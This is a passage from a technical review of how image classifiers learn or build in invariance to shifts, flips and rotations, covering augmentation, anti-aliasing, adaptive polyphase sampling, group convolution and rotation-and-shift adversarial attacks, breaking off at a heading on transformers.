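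Nordenfors and Flinth tested the condition on the architecture with ensembles of 1,000 small networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits randomly rotated by quarter turns. They then showed the ensembles greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, which look nothing like digits. The ensemble with symmetrically shaped filters gave an average of 3.89 of the four orientations the same label as the upright image. The average was still 3.66 for the ensemble with lopsided filters, which violate the condition. Their theorem does not explain why the second ensemble came so close.

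Gerken and Kessel compared ensembles with single networks. In one experiment, fully connected networks learned to predict the energy of a five-by-five grid of magnetic spins, which quarter turns do not affect. On random inputs far from the training data, the predictions of a large ensemble varied across the four orientations by about 0.8% of a typical energy. Those of single networks varied by 82%. In another experiment, convolutional networks trained on rotated pictures of clothing and then classified digits:

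| Method | Orientations with the same label, out of 4 | Out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| augmentation, single network | 3.41 | 12.77 |
| augmentation, ensemble of 100 | 3.85 | 15.24 |
| rotation-equivariant architecture | 4.00 | 15.08 |

The counts include the upright image, so the single network changed its label on about 20% of the quarter-turned copies. With 16 orientations, interpolation keeps even the equivariant architecture from being exactly equivariant.

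An exactly invariant ensemble gives every image, including an adversarial one, the same label as its flipped copy, so flipping an adversarial image would never correct its label. But an attacker usually faces a single network, and the theorems don't cover single networks.

*Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) extends this work to networks that learn a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single set of weights. It gives conditions for exact equivariance and bounds on the error.

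### Mirrored filters and flipped photographs

Olah and colleagues found that the rotated and mirrored detectors in InceptionV1 also have matching connections. A late curve detector receives positive weights from early detectors for curves in the same orientation and negative weights from those for the opposite orientation, and this whole pattern rotates with the late detector's orientation. Olah and colleagues also trained a network with rotational symmetry built into half of its neurons. It was very inaccurate, but it developed similar families of detectors for curves, boundaries and fur.

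In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) measured how closely whole networks approach this structure for flips. They made a copy of a trained network with every filter mirrored, reordered the copy's channels to match the original's as closely as possible, and averaged the weights of the two versions. If every layer had exact flip symmetry, the two versions would be identical and averaging would change nothing. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet with a standard recipe, the merged network's accuracy was 2.9 percentage points below the average accuracy of the two versions. Merging two separately trained ResNet50s lowers accuracy by about 20 points.

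They also compared each network's output for an image with its output for the flipped image. The error below is the size of the difference divided by the average size of the two outputs. The networks are VGG11s trained on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Accuracy | Flip error |
|---|---|---|
| no flips | 87.9% | 0.41 |
| random flips | 90.1% | 0.28 |
| random flips and a penalty on the difference | 89.2% | 0.06 |
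| the same, with the penalty starting after a fifth of training | 90.2% | 0.13 |
| flip-equivariant architecture | 89.9% | 0.000001 |

Bökman and Kahl found that random flips reduced the error by only about a third, even on training images, where augmentation should work best. Penalising the difference directly worked much better. On ImageNet, such a penalty reduced ResNet50's error from 0.23 to 0.07, while accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.4%.

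Part of the mismatch in ResNet50 comes from the architecture. A layer with a stride of two starts at the left edge of a 224-pixel-wide image but does not reach the right edge, so flipping the image changes which positions the layer keeps. Mirroring all the filters of the trained ResNet50 reduced its accuracy from 76.1% to 74.6%. This suggests that an ensemble of such networks would not quite meet Nordenfors and Flinth's condition on the architecture.

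It is less clear how many labels change under a flip. With a flip error of 0.23, the label may stay the same if the top class leads by a wide margin, or change if the top two classes are nearly tied. *KS(conf)* (2018), which presents a test for detecting unusual inputs to a classifier, reports that horizontal flips left the distribution of confidence scores unchanged for all the networks it examined. But this distribution can stay the same even when many individual predictions change.

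*Encoding Involutory Invariances in Neural Networks* (2021) gives the most direct count of how often flipping an image changes a network's label. On a dataset of 165 photographs of 15 people's faces, an ordinary network trained with random flips still changed its label on more than 10% of the images when they were flipped. A result from such a small dataset is weak evidence about classifiers trained on millions of photographs. The changes probably occur mostly on images the network gets wrong. In the examples in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018), the output stayed fairly constant under flips and other mild changes when the label was correct, but varied a lot when it was wrong.

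### Augmentation or variety in the photographs?

Photographs already show objects at many positions and sizes, so a network can learn some invariance without augmentation. To try to separate the effect of the photographs from that of augmentation, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, compared a ResNet18 and a vision transformer before training, after training on plain ImageNet photographs, and after training with random crops and flips. They measured how much a transformation changes the network's internal description of an image just before the final layer. The measure is 1 if the description stays the same and 0 if it changes as much as it would if the image were replaced with a random other one.

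Training on plain photographs made both networks more invariant to shifts, and augmentation added only a little more invariance. The transformer was slightly more invariant to shifts than the convolutional network, even before training. Training made the networks less invariant to rotation, which makes sense because most photographs are upright and a network can benefit from using that fact. Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that invariance comes mainly from the data.

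This conclusion applies to the standard crops and flips, which include no rotations. Augmentation can have a larger effect when it includes the transformations used in the test. *SEIS* (2026) introduces scores for the symmetry of a network's layers. In its experiments, training with affine transformations (combinations of shifts, rotations, scaling and shearing) raised an equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62.

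Bouchacourt and colleagues also found that shifting the training images by up to 30% raised ResNet18's accuracy from 63.5% to 69.1%. That is a large gain for such a small increase in invariance. The reduced variance that Chen and colleagues describe could explain some of the gain.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, used the Lie derivative to compare 410 trained classifiers. It measures how fast the output changes as the image begins to move or turn. For a classifier's scores f, the Lie derivative for rotation is the limit of (f(image turned by t) − f(image)) / t as t approaches zero. They square it and average it over the outputs and many images, so an invariant classifier scores zero.

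More accurate models tended to have smaller equivariance errors for shifts, rotations and shearing. Among models of equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than transformers. Blurring before subsampling, as in Zhang's anti-aliased networks, reduced the error of a ResNet-50, but larger models, more data and better training recipes could reduce it further. Some of these recipes mix pairs of images, which has no obvious connection with symmetry.

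The chain rule makes it possible to divide the error among the layers. In convolutional networks, much of it came from subsampling and nonlinear functions, and in vision transformers the largest share came from cutting the image into patches. In ResNet-50, each layer's share was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts, which suggests that aliasing is a shared cause.

The link between accuracy and symmetry may not extend to flips. The Lie derivative cannot measure flip symmetry, because no series of tiny movements within the image plane turns a picture into its mirror image. Bökman and Kahl's newer ResNet50 recipe gave higher accuracy than the older one (80.3% against 76.1%) but also a larger flip error (0.28 against 0.23).

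Gruver and colleagues also found larger errors on test images than on training images, and the largest errors on medical images, which were unlike both. The gap was similar for convolutional networks and transformers. We would expect errors to grow this way if networks learn symmetry mainly around the examples they have seen. This matters for adversarial images because they also lie outside the training data.

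### When a transformation changes the right label

Flipping a "b" turns it into a "d", and flipping a road sign that requires a left turn produces one that requires a right turn. Turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9. If augmentation keeps the old labels, the network is trained on the same picture with two different labels. If both labels are equally common, the lowest average cross-entropy loss the network can reach on these images is 0.69, which it gets by giving each label a probability of 0.5.

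Handwritten 6s and 9s must usually differ by more than a half turn, because a network can learn to tell them apart even when they are rotated. Gruver and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on other images and trained it further on MNIST digits turned to random angles. It misclassified only 1.14% of the test digits. About a fifth of the digits are 6s and 9s, so if the two were identical after a half turn, the error could not be much below 10%.

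In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) investigated how much a flip changes ordinary photographs. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect whether Instagram pictures of people had been mirrored, and it was right 92% of the time. It relied partly on traces of image compression that no viewer would notice. A network trained on random crops, which hide the most obvious of these traces, was right 80% of the time, and one trained on random crops of pictures without text was right 74% of the time. The remaining clues included shirt collars, which button on a particular side, and guitars, which most people hold the same way round. On a second collection of photographs, these two networks were right only 59% and 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

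Flips do no harm if the task is to name the object, because a mirrored guitarist is still a guitarist, but they are harmful if the task is to tell whether the guitarist is left-handed. *KS(conf)* also gives this example.

An equivariant network, which has the symmetry built in, has the same problem. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves that when such a network trains by gradient descent, the orientation of each training example has no effect on the weight updates. The network therefore learns the same thing from upright photographs as from a fully augmented set, and in both cases it loses whatever information the upright orientation carried.

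### Learned or built-in symmetry?

The pretrained transformer had a 1.14% error rate on rotated digits, half the 2.28% of an early group-equivariant network, but a later rotation-equivariant design reached 0.68%. The transformer had an advantage in this comparison because of its large-scale pretraining.

Some fields have nevertheless moved from built-in to learned symmetry. AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, replaced the exact symmetry of AlphaFold2 with augmentation. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied which symmetries a small transformer can learn from a limited number of transformed copies of three-dimensional shapes, given as lists of points. On everyday objects, the transformer needed few copies to learn shifts and changes of size, and more to learn rotations. It did worse on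 combinations of these, and worst on transformations that distort angles, such as shearing, even with many copies.

The transformer also stayed largely invariant to shifts, rotations and changes of size beyond the range it had trained on. This is more encouraging than the results for images, but points are an easier case because a computer can rotate their coordinates almost exactly, without the interpolation and aliasing that affect pixels.

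One of the main objections to built-in symmetry, the extra computation, is becoming weaker for flips. Symmetric networks usually need more computation per weight because they use each weight in several places. *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) presents flip-equivariant versions of modern image classifiers that need about as much computation per weight as ordinary ones.

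## Can the symmetries be built in exactly?

A convolutional network can be exactly invariant to circular shifts, flips and quarter turns, whatever its weights, if every layer meets certain conditions. For other rotations, the invariance is only approximate because of the pixel grid. Depending on the design, these guarantees add about a tenth to the running time or multiply it several times over.

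### Blurring before subsampling

Engineers usually prevent aliasing by blurring a signal before subsampling it, which removes the detail that the coarser grid cannot represent. Early convolutional networks did this with average pooling, but max-pooling proved more accurate and replaced it. Max-pooling is equivalent to taking the maximum over a window at every position and then subsampling, and Zhang inserted a blur between these two steps. Zhang similarly replaced a convolution with a stride of two with a stride-one convolution, followed by the ReLU, the blur and the subsampling.

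In the earlier max-pooling example, the dense maximum was 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and subsampling returned either 0, 1, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 1, 1. A blur with weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 changes the dense maximum to 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75. Subsampling now returns either 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. Both average 0.75, because the blur cancels the wave that repeats every two positions. The blur also halves the slower wave that repeats every four positions, so the layer loses some detail that the coarser grid could have represented.

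The two results still differ, and a nonlinear function such as the earlier threshold can make the difference larger again. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) points out that more blurring doesn't solve this, because the two sets of samples differ even after a perfect filter.

On ImageNet, a blur five positions wide raised ResNet-50's consistency from 89.2% to 91.3% and its accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%. About four fifths of the label changes remained. One reason may be that Zhang left the network's first strided convolution unblurred to save computation. The effect was larger on CIFAR-10, where a blur seven positions wide raised the consistency of a VGG network trained without shifted images from 88.1% to 98.1%. Training on shifted images without the blur gave 96.6%, and using both gave 98.8%. This blur added about 12% to the running time.

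Zhang also let training adjust the weights of a five-wide blur, and consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. As with augmentation, the loss does not directly reward invariance. Azulay and Weiss found that on photographs unlike those in the training set, a one-pixel shift still changed the blurred ImageNet networks' labels up to 20% of the time.

### Choosing the grid from the content

A layer with a stride of two can keep either the odd or the even positions of a signal. Ordinary networks always keep the same set, while Chaman and Dokmanić's method, adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), keeps whichever set has the larger L2 norm. APS needs no blur. The table shows APS applied to the first section's six-pixel signal, whose ends join in a circle.

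| Signal | Odd positions (ordinary stride) | Even positions | APS keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| original: (0, 1, 3, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| shifted by one: (0, 0, 1, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| shifted by two: (0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 3) |
| shifted by three: (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 3) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |

With the ordinary stride, the total alternates between 3 and 1 as the signal moves. With APS it is always 3.

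This works for any signal because a circular shift never mixes the two sets. It either moves the values around within each set or swaps the two sets. The norm does not depend on the order of the values, so the layer selects the same set of values before and after the shift, and its output can only shift. The ReLU and the next convolution preserve that shift, so the same argument applies at the next stride. The average at the end of the network removes the remaining shift.

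An image has four candidate sets, and all channels use the same one. The width and height must be divisible by the total stride, because a shift mixes the sets if the number of positions is odd. A 224-pixel image meets this condition in a ResNet. The choice is ambiguous if two sets have the same norm, but such ties changed the label of at most 10 of the 50,000 ImageNet test images.

Chaman and Dokmanić compared the methods in a ResNet-18 with circular padding. None of the networks trained on shifted images.

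| Subsampling | CIFAR-10 consistency | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet consistency | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 90.9% | 92.0% | 80.4% | 64.9% |
| blur | 98.2% | 94.3% | 87.9% | 66.9% |
| APS | 100% | 94.0% | 100% | 67.1% |
| APS and blur | 100% | 94.5% | 99.98% | 67.5% |

The invariance is present before training and does not depend on the kind of image. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, the consistency of the blurred network fell to 89.2%. The consistency of a network with ordinary subsampling, trained on shifted images, fell from 97.8% to 84.9%. APS stayed at 100% consistency, although it classified fewer than half of these images correctly.

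With zero padding and shifts that crop the image, APS lost its advantage over blurring. On CIFAR-10, both the APS and the blurred ResNet-18 were 95.1% consistent, compared with 90.8% for the ordinary one. Also, when two sets have nearly equal norms, a tiny change in the pixel values can switch which set APS chooses and give the next layer quite different values. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the largest-norm rule with one that the network learns, while keeping the exact invariance.

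### Shifts by a fraction of a pixel

APS works only if the shift preserves the pixel values, which a half-pixel shift doesn't. *Alias-Free Convnets* instead removes aliasing from every layer, including the nonlinear functions. Unlike the ReLU, a polynomial creates only a limited range of new frequencies, since squaring a wave at most doubles its frequency. The network therefore replaces the usual nonlinear function with a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², whose coefficients it learns, and applies it in four steps:

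1. Compute extra values between the existing ones, so that the finer grid has room for higher frequencies.
2. Apply the polynomial to every value.
3. Remove all frequencies that the original grid cannot represent.
4. Return to the original grid.

The earlier wave 1, 0, −1, 0 and its half-pixel shift, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71, show why the finer grid is necessary. Squaring them on the original grid gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. Both average 0.5, but squaring again would give averages of 0.5 and 0.25. On a grid twice as fine, the squares of the original wave are 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5. This is a constant 0.5 plus a wave too fast for the original grid. Removing that wave leaves 0.5 everywhere, as it does for the shifted copy.

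The network is based on ConvNeXt. Its blur is a perfect low-pass filter, and its normalisation layers divide a whole feature map by one number, because dividing each position by its own number would be another source of aliasing. These are its ImageNet results under circular shifts:

| Version of ConvNeXt | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
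| ordinary | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% | 1.4 ms |
| APS | 82.1% | 99.998% | 93.2% | 1.6 ms |
| alias-free | 81.0% | 100% | 100% | 9.2 ms |

Without the finer grid, the alias-free version was only 97.0% consistent, even with all the other changes. Training took 418 hours instead of 84, though more efficient software could probably reduce the gap. The guarantee covers circular shifts with ideal interpolation, which are realistic for panoramic cameras and for objects on a uniform background.

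### Group convolution

Group convolution, which Cohen and Welling introduced, uses the same weights in every orientation as well as at every position.

The first layer, often known as the lifting layer, makes four copies of each filter, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and slides each copy over the image. Its output is

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y),

where f is the image, ψ is the filter, y runs over the pixels, and g runs over all combinations of a shift and a quarter turn. Each filter thus produces four feature maps. Suppose a filter responds to edges that are bright on the right. Its copies, turning counterclockwise, respond to edges that are bright at the top, on the left and at the bottom. When the image makes a quarter turn counterclockwise, an edge that was bright on the right becomes bright at the top. The response moves to the next map, and its position turns with the image.

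Filters in later layers need a separate slice of weights for each of the four orientations in their input. For example, a filter can detect the bottom-left corner of a bright square by looking for a bright-right edge one pixel to the left and a bright-top edge one pixel below. The bottom-right corner has a bright-top edge one pixel below and a bright-left edge one pixel to the right. To turn the filter, the network must therefore rotate each slice and assign it to the next orientation. If it only rotated the slices, the filter would look for a bright-right edge below the corner, where the square has none. The layer applies the filter in all four orientations and again produces four maps.

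The ReLU preserves this structure because it acts on each value separately. Any constant a layer adds must be the same for all four maps. After the last convolution, the network takes the largest of the four values at each position, producing a single map that turns with the image. Averaging this map over all positions makes the output invariant.

To include reflections, the network uses eight copies of each filter, four of them mirrored. A quarter turn of the image cycles the responses within each set of four, and a flip swaps the two sets. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) applies such networks to microscope images of tissue, which have no natural orientation.

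Cohen and Welling's experiments support their warning against making a network invariant too early. On randomly rotated MNIST digits, an ordinary network had an error rate of 5.03%. Taking the maximum over rotations after every layer reduced it to 3.21%, and doing so only at the end reduced it to 2.28%. Group convolution also helped on upright photographs. Building in rotations and reflections reduced the error rate of a 44-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 9.45% to 6.46% without augmentation and from 5.61% to 4.94% with it, while keeping the number of weights almost the same.

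Turning the small filters takes very little computation, but processing the extra feature maps takes much more. An ordinary layer with 64 maps in, 64 maps out and three-by-three filters has 36,864 weights and needs that many multiplications per position. A group-convolution layer with the same number of weights has 32 channels of four maps each, or 128 maps in and 128 out, and needs 147,456 multiplications. Quarter turns therefore require four times the computation, and adding reflections raises this to about eight times. If the layer is limited to 64 maps in and 64 out, the computation stays the same, but the number of weights falls to a quarter.

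### Finer angles

A quarter turn only rearranges the nine weights of a three-by-three filter, but a 45-degree turn needs values between them. Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, build filters from functions on the continuous plane. Each function is a ring around the filter's centre multiplied by a wave that runs around the ring, cos(μφ) or sin(μφ), where φ is the angle and μ is the number of cycles. Turning the wave by an angle θ gives

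cos(μ(φ − θ)) = cos(μθ) cos(μφ) + sin(μθ) sin(μφ),

a weighted sum of the same two functions. The network can therefore calculate a filter at any angle without interpolation. Filters with this property are called steerable, and training adjusts how much of each function they contain.

The formula is exact on the plane, but the network uses the filter's values only at the pixels. The eight pixels around the centre lie at 45-degree intervals. A wave with eight cycles around the centre can equal 1 at all of them, so it looks like a constant there. After a turn of 22.5 degrees it equals −1 at all eight, whereas a real constant would not change. Weiler and Cesa reduce this error by leaving out waves with too many cycles for the pixels in their ring to capture. But the image is also on a grid, so symmetry under rotations other than quarter turns remains approximate.

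On digits that were both rotated and mirrored, the error rate fell as the number of orientations grew, then levelled off at 8 to 12. More orientations require more feature maps, so there is little reason to go beyond that range on such images.

Weiler and Cesa also let a network's later layers have less symmetry than its early ones. Small details such as edges occur in every orientation, but whole scenes are usually upright. The early layers can be equivariant to rotations and flips and the later ones only to flips, so the network can still use a photograph's upright orientation. Their networks were more accurate than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even with strong augmentation.

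### When the stride does not fit the image

Group convolution does not guarantee exact symmetry even for quarter turns, as Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023) showed in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*. The cause is the same as for flips in ResNet50: a strided layer that starts at one edge may stop short of the other. A layer avoids this only if

(i − k) mod s = 0,

where i is the width of its input including padding, k is the width of the filter and s is the stride. Pooling five pixels in pairs breaks the symmetry, for example, because (5 − 2) mod 2 is 1.

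To test the rule, Edixhoven and colleagues trained a small group-convolution network to distinguish an image from its own quarter turn, which an invariant network cannot do. The network told the two apart perfectly with a 32-pixel image but failed with a 33-pixel image.

Cohen and Welling's digit network satisfies the rule with 28-pixel images. Their CIFAR-10 ResNet breaks it, because it applies three-wide filters with a stride of two to 32-pixel images. The usual ImageNet width of 224 pixels breaks the rule in the first layer of a ResNet, but a width of 225 would satisfy it at all five steps that halve the width.

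Edixhoven and colleagues found that the equivariance error in the last stage of a ResNet-18 with group convolutions grew during ImageNet training until it exceeded its value at the random starting weights. For networks trained without rotations, they also compared accuracy on upright images with average accuracy over all four orientations.

| Network | CIFAR-10, upright | CIFAR-10, four orientations | ImageNet, upright | ImageNet, four orientations |
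|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 93.2% | 52.7% | 70.0% | 48.1% |
| group convolution, stride does not fit | 94.8% | 79.2% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| group convolution, stride fits | 93.4% | 93.4% | 72.6% | 72.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the inexact network was slightly more accurate on upright images, probably because it could use their orientation. On ImageNet it had no such advantage, and its accuracy on the rotated images alone was only about 56%. Experiments on "rotation-equivariant" networks are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the image size and strides.

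The rule also conflicts with the condition for circular shifts. In a ResNet, exact quarter turns require a width one pixel above a multiple of 32, but APS requires a multiple of 32. *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2021) resolves this by using the content to choose the grid for rotations as well as shifts. Its layer finds the strongest response in the feature map and keeps the positions that are a whole number of strides away from it. The strongest response turns with the image, so the grid does too. The layer also passes on the grid's position so that information about the object's location is not lost.

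Xu and colleagues tested this in autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, but not in classifiers. The training images showed simple shapes in the top-left quarter, rotated by at most 90 degrees. A network with both shifts and quarter turns built in also reconstructed shapes well at other positions and orientations.

### Averaging and standard poses

Any existing network f becomes exactly invariant to a finite group if it averages its scores over the image's orbit:

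F(x) = average over all g in G of f(gx).

Averaging the outputs of a network f over every transformation of an input x gives an exactly invariant result, because transforming x only changes the order of the terms. This requires no retraining, and the invariance holds for every input, including adversarial ones. The average takes two runs of the network for flips and eight for flips and quarter turns. Circular shifts take 1,024 runs for a 32-pixel image and 50,176 for a 224-pixel image. Averaging over a few random transformations takes fewer runs but is only approximately invariant. Averaging also doesn't share weights within an image as group convolution does, so f still needs separate filters for the four corners of a square.

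Another option is to turn every image to a standard pose before classifying it. A program could, for example, rotate each image by quarter turns until its brightest quadrant is at the top left. The network would then receive the same picture for all four orientations of an image and would need to run only once. APS selects its grid in a similar way, and both methods have the same weakness. If two quadrants are almost equally bright, a slight change in lighting can change which one is brightest and turn the picture by 90 degrees.

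### Does built-in symmetry still pay at large scale?

Large models can learn symmetries from augmented data, and specialised equivariant layers can be slow. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared transformers with and without built-in symmetry on a simulation of interacting rigid bodies. The equivariant models needed less data, but ordinary models closed this gap when trained with augmentation for long enough. The equivariant models still did better at every compute budget tested.

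*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) studies models that predict the forces between atoms and finds that equivariance becomes more important as models grow. It also cites evidence to the contrary, including earlier work in which ordinary architectures with augmentation matched equivariant ones given enough computing power.

Both comparisons come from physics, where the laws are the same in every orientation, so a symmetric model loses nothing. Photographs are usually upright, so the advantage may be smaller for them. Gruver and colleagues found that larger models and better training could reduce a classifier's equivariance error for shifts more than blurring did. Building in rotations would probably save more data than building in shifts, because the transformer that Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained in 2026 needed more transformed copies to learn rotations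 than to learn shifts. The ImageNet results for exact symmetry come from small networks, ResNet-18 and the smallest version of ConvNeXt, so it is unclear whether the gains in accuracy would last in much larger ones.

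## Can a rotation or a shift alone fool a network?

A small rotation or shift, chosen by an attacker, is often enough to make a network misclassify an image. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tests such attacks on digits and photographs, and notes that Fawzi and Frossard reported the effect for small images in 2015.

### Searching for the worst movement

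Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size. The limit was 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for ImageNet photographs 299 pixels wide. Black pixels filled the gaps. Each attack consists of an angle θ and two offsets, δu and δv. Measured from the centre of the image, the pixel at (u, v) moves to

u' = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu,
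v' = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv,

and bilinear interpolation supplies the values that fall between pixels.

The experiments used three methods to search for harmful combinations of rotation and shift. The grid search tries 31 angles, five horizontal offsets and five vertical offsets, or 775 combinations, and succeeds if any of them causes an error. The worst-of-10 attack tries ten random combinations and keeps the most harmful. Both need only the network's outputs, while the gradient attack also needs its weights. The gradient attack takes 200 steps of PGD, adjusting the angle and offsets instead of the pixel values.

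The table gives the accuracy under each attack. The augmented networks trained on random movements from the same range.

| Network | Original images | One random movement | Gradient attack | Worst of 10 | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, augmented | 99.5% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
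| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.0% | 90.9% | 85.9% | 79.9% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, augmented | 66.0% | 68.6% | 66.1% | 50.6% | 32.9% |

Rotations lower accuracy more than shifts do. On CIFAR-10, the grid search reduced the standard network's accuracy to 24.7% with rotations alone and to 66.2% with shifts alone. This network had trained on random crops, which resemble shifts. When trained without them, its accuracy under shifts was 46.1%.

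The errors occur even when no part of the image is cut off. When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole image in view, and trained new networks on the bordered images, the grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. Accuracy also depends on what fills the gaps left by a rotation or shift. A CIFAR-10 network trained with augmentation that filled the gaps with black was right 59.9% of the time under a grid search that also used black, but only 40.6% of the time when the search used mirrored pixels.

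The gradient attack did worse than ten random guesses on all six networks. It did not lower the augmented ImageNet network's accuracy at all, so anyone who relied on it would have judged that network robust. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift and found many separate peaks, most of them low. Gradient steps climb the nearest peak and stop there. On MNIST there were also large flat regions, where the gradient gives no useful direction. For pixel perturbations, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD reached similar losses from every starting point. An attacker who can adjust thousands of pixels can usually find another way to raise the loss, which is often impossible with only three numbers. But with so few numbers, an attacker can try hundreds of combinations, a search that would be hopeless over pixels.

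### Average and worst-case accuracy

Accuracy under random movements is a poor guide to accuracy under the worst movement, because the grid search succeeds if the network misclassifies an image at even one of the 775 points. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images were misclassified at only a small share of the grid points, although a significant fraction were misclassified at a fifth or more. The harmful angles were scattered, so a network can be right at two angles and wrong at one between them.

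Some images are much more vulnerable than others, which makes the worst case even harder to predict. The standard CIFAR-10 network classified 60.9% of images correctly after one random movement, and the worst-of-10 attack reduced its accuracy to 20.1%. If all images were equally vulnerable and the ten attempts were independent, accuracy would have fallen to 0.609¹⁰, or 0.7%.

Augmentation improves average accuracy more reliably than worst-case accuracy, because it minimises the average loss over the transformations. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy by 5 percentage points under one random movement but by only 1.5 points under the grid search. It also lowered accuracy on the original images by 10 points.

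Adversarial training on pixel perturbations did not reliably help either. It raised accuracy under the grid search from 2.8% to 6.0% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 26.0% to 1.2% on MNIST. When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel perturbations with rotations and shifts, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

### Does built-in rotation symmetry help?

An early study of this question, *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018), compared a 44-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a group-convolution version that has quarter turns and reflections built in. Both had the same number of weights. On the original images, the ResNet had an error rate of 8.9% and the group-convolution version 6.1%. The attacks rotated each correctly classified image by up to 10 degrees and shifted it by up to 3 pixels. The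 success rate is the average share of these movements that caused an error.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet | Group-convolution ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| rotations and shifts | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| rotations only | 77.9% | 52.1% |
| shifts only | 88.8% | 66.5% |
| smooth distortions | 83.4% | 83.1% |

These success rates are averages, so shifts alone can have a higher rate than rotations and shifts together. In a worst-case test, shifts alone could not do better, because the combined attack includes every pure shift. The smooth distortions come from a different attack, which uses gradients to move neighbouring pixels by slightly different amounts, stretching the image.

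A network with exact symmetry under quarter turns can still change its scores when an image is rotated by 10 degrees. The scores must be the same at 10, 100, 190 and 280 degrees, but they can differ from those of the upright image. For example, a score could vary with the angle θ as cos(4θ), which is 1 at every quarter turn but 0.77 at 10 degrees and −0.5 at 30 degrees.

Group convolution may still help indirectly. It applies each learned filter in four orientations, so the network may learn more from the same photographs. Ordinary convolution already shares its weights across positions, yet the success rate of shifts also fell by 22 points, which suggests that something like this happened.

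But the CIFAR-10 success rates are suspiciously high. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, even a network trained without random crops classified 82% of images correctly after a random shift of up to 3 pixels. The ordinary ResNet in Dumont and colleagues' study failed on 89% of such shifts, about as often as a network that gave every image the same label would. Birds were the exception, with success rates below 20% for every image, and the size of the rotation made almost no difference. Dumont and colleagues suggest that the network had learned nearly invariant features for birds. But the figures would also fit a network that labels almost every moved image a bird, perhaps because the image processing changed more than the position.

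On other datasets, the attacks succeeded much less often and the benefit was less consistent. On MNIST, combined movements succeeded 6.2% of the time against an ordinary network, 3.4% against one with group convolution, and 20.5% against a harmonic network, whose filters are designed for rotations by any angle. On ImageNet, the rate was 6.8% against an ordinary network and 5.7% against one with rotating filters, which did slightly worse than the ordinary network against shifts alone.

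A later worst-case test also found that building symmetry into a network had limited benefit on its own. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, ran a grid search over rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 9.5% for an ordinary ResNet and 16.9% for one with group convolution. When the networks also trained on random rotations and shifts, the figures were 58.3% and 71.6%, so group convolution helped more with this augmentation than without it.

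Dumont and colleagues also tried two pixel attacks, FGSM and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. In almost all cases, both attacks completely fooled the ordinary and the rotation-equivariant networks. Dumont and colleagues conclude that rotation equivariance gives no significant protection against pixel perturbations. But DeepFool enlarges its perturbation until it succeeds, so we can't tell from its success rate whether one network requires a larger perturbation than another, and the paper does not report the perturbation sizes.

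### Transformers and other recent networks

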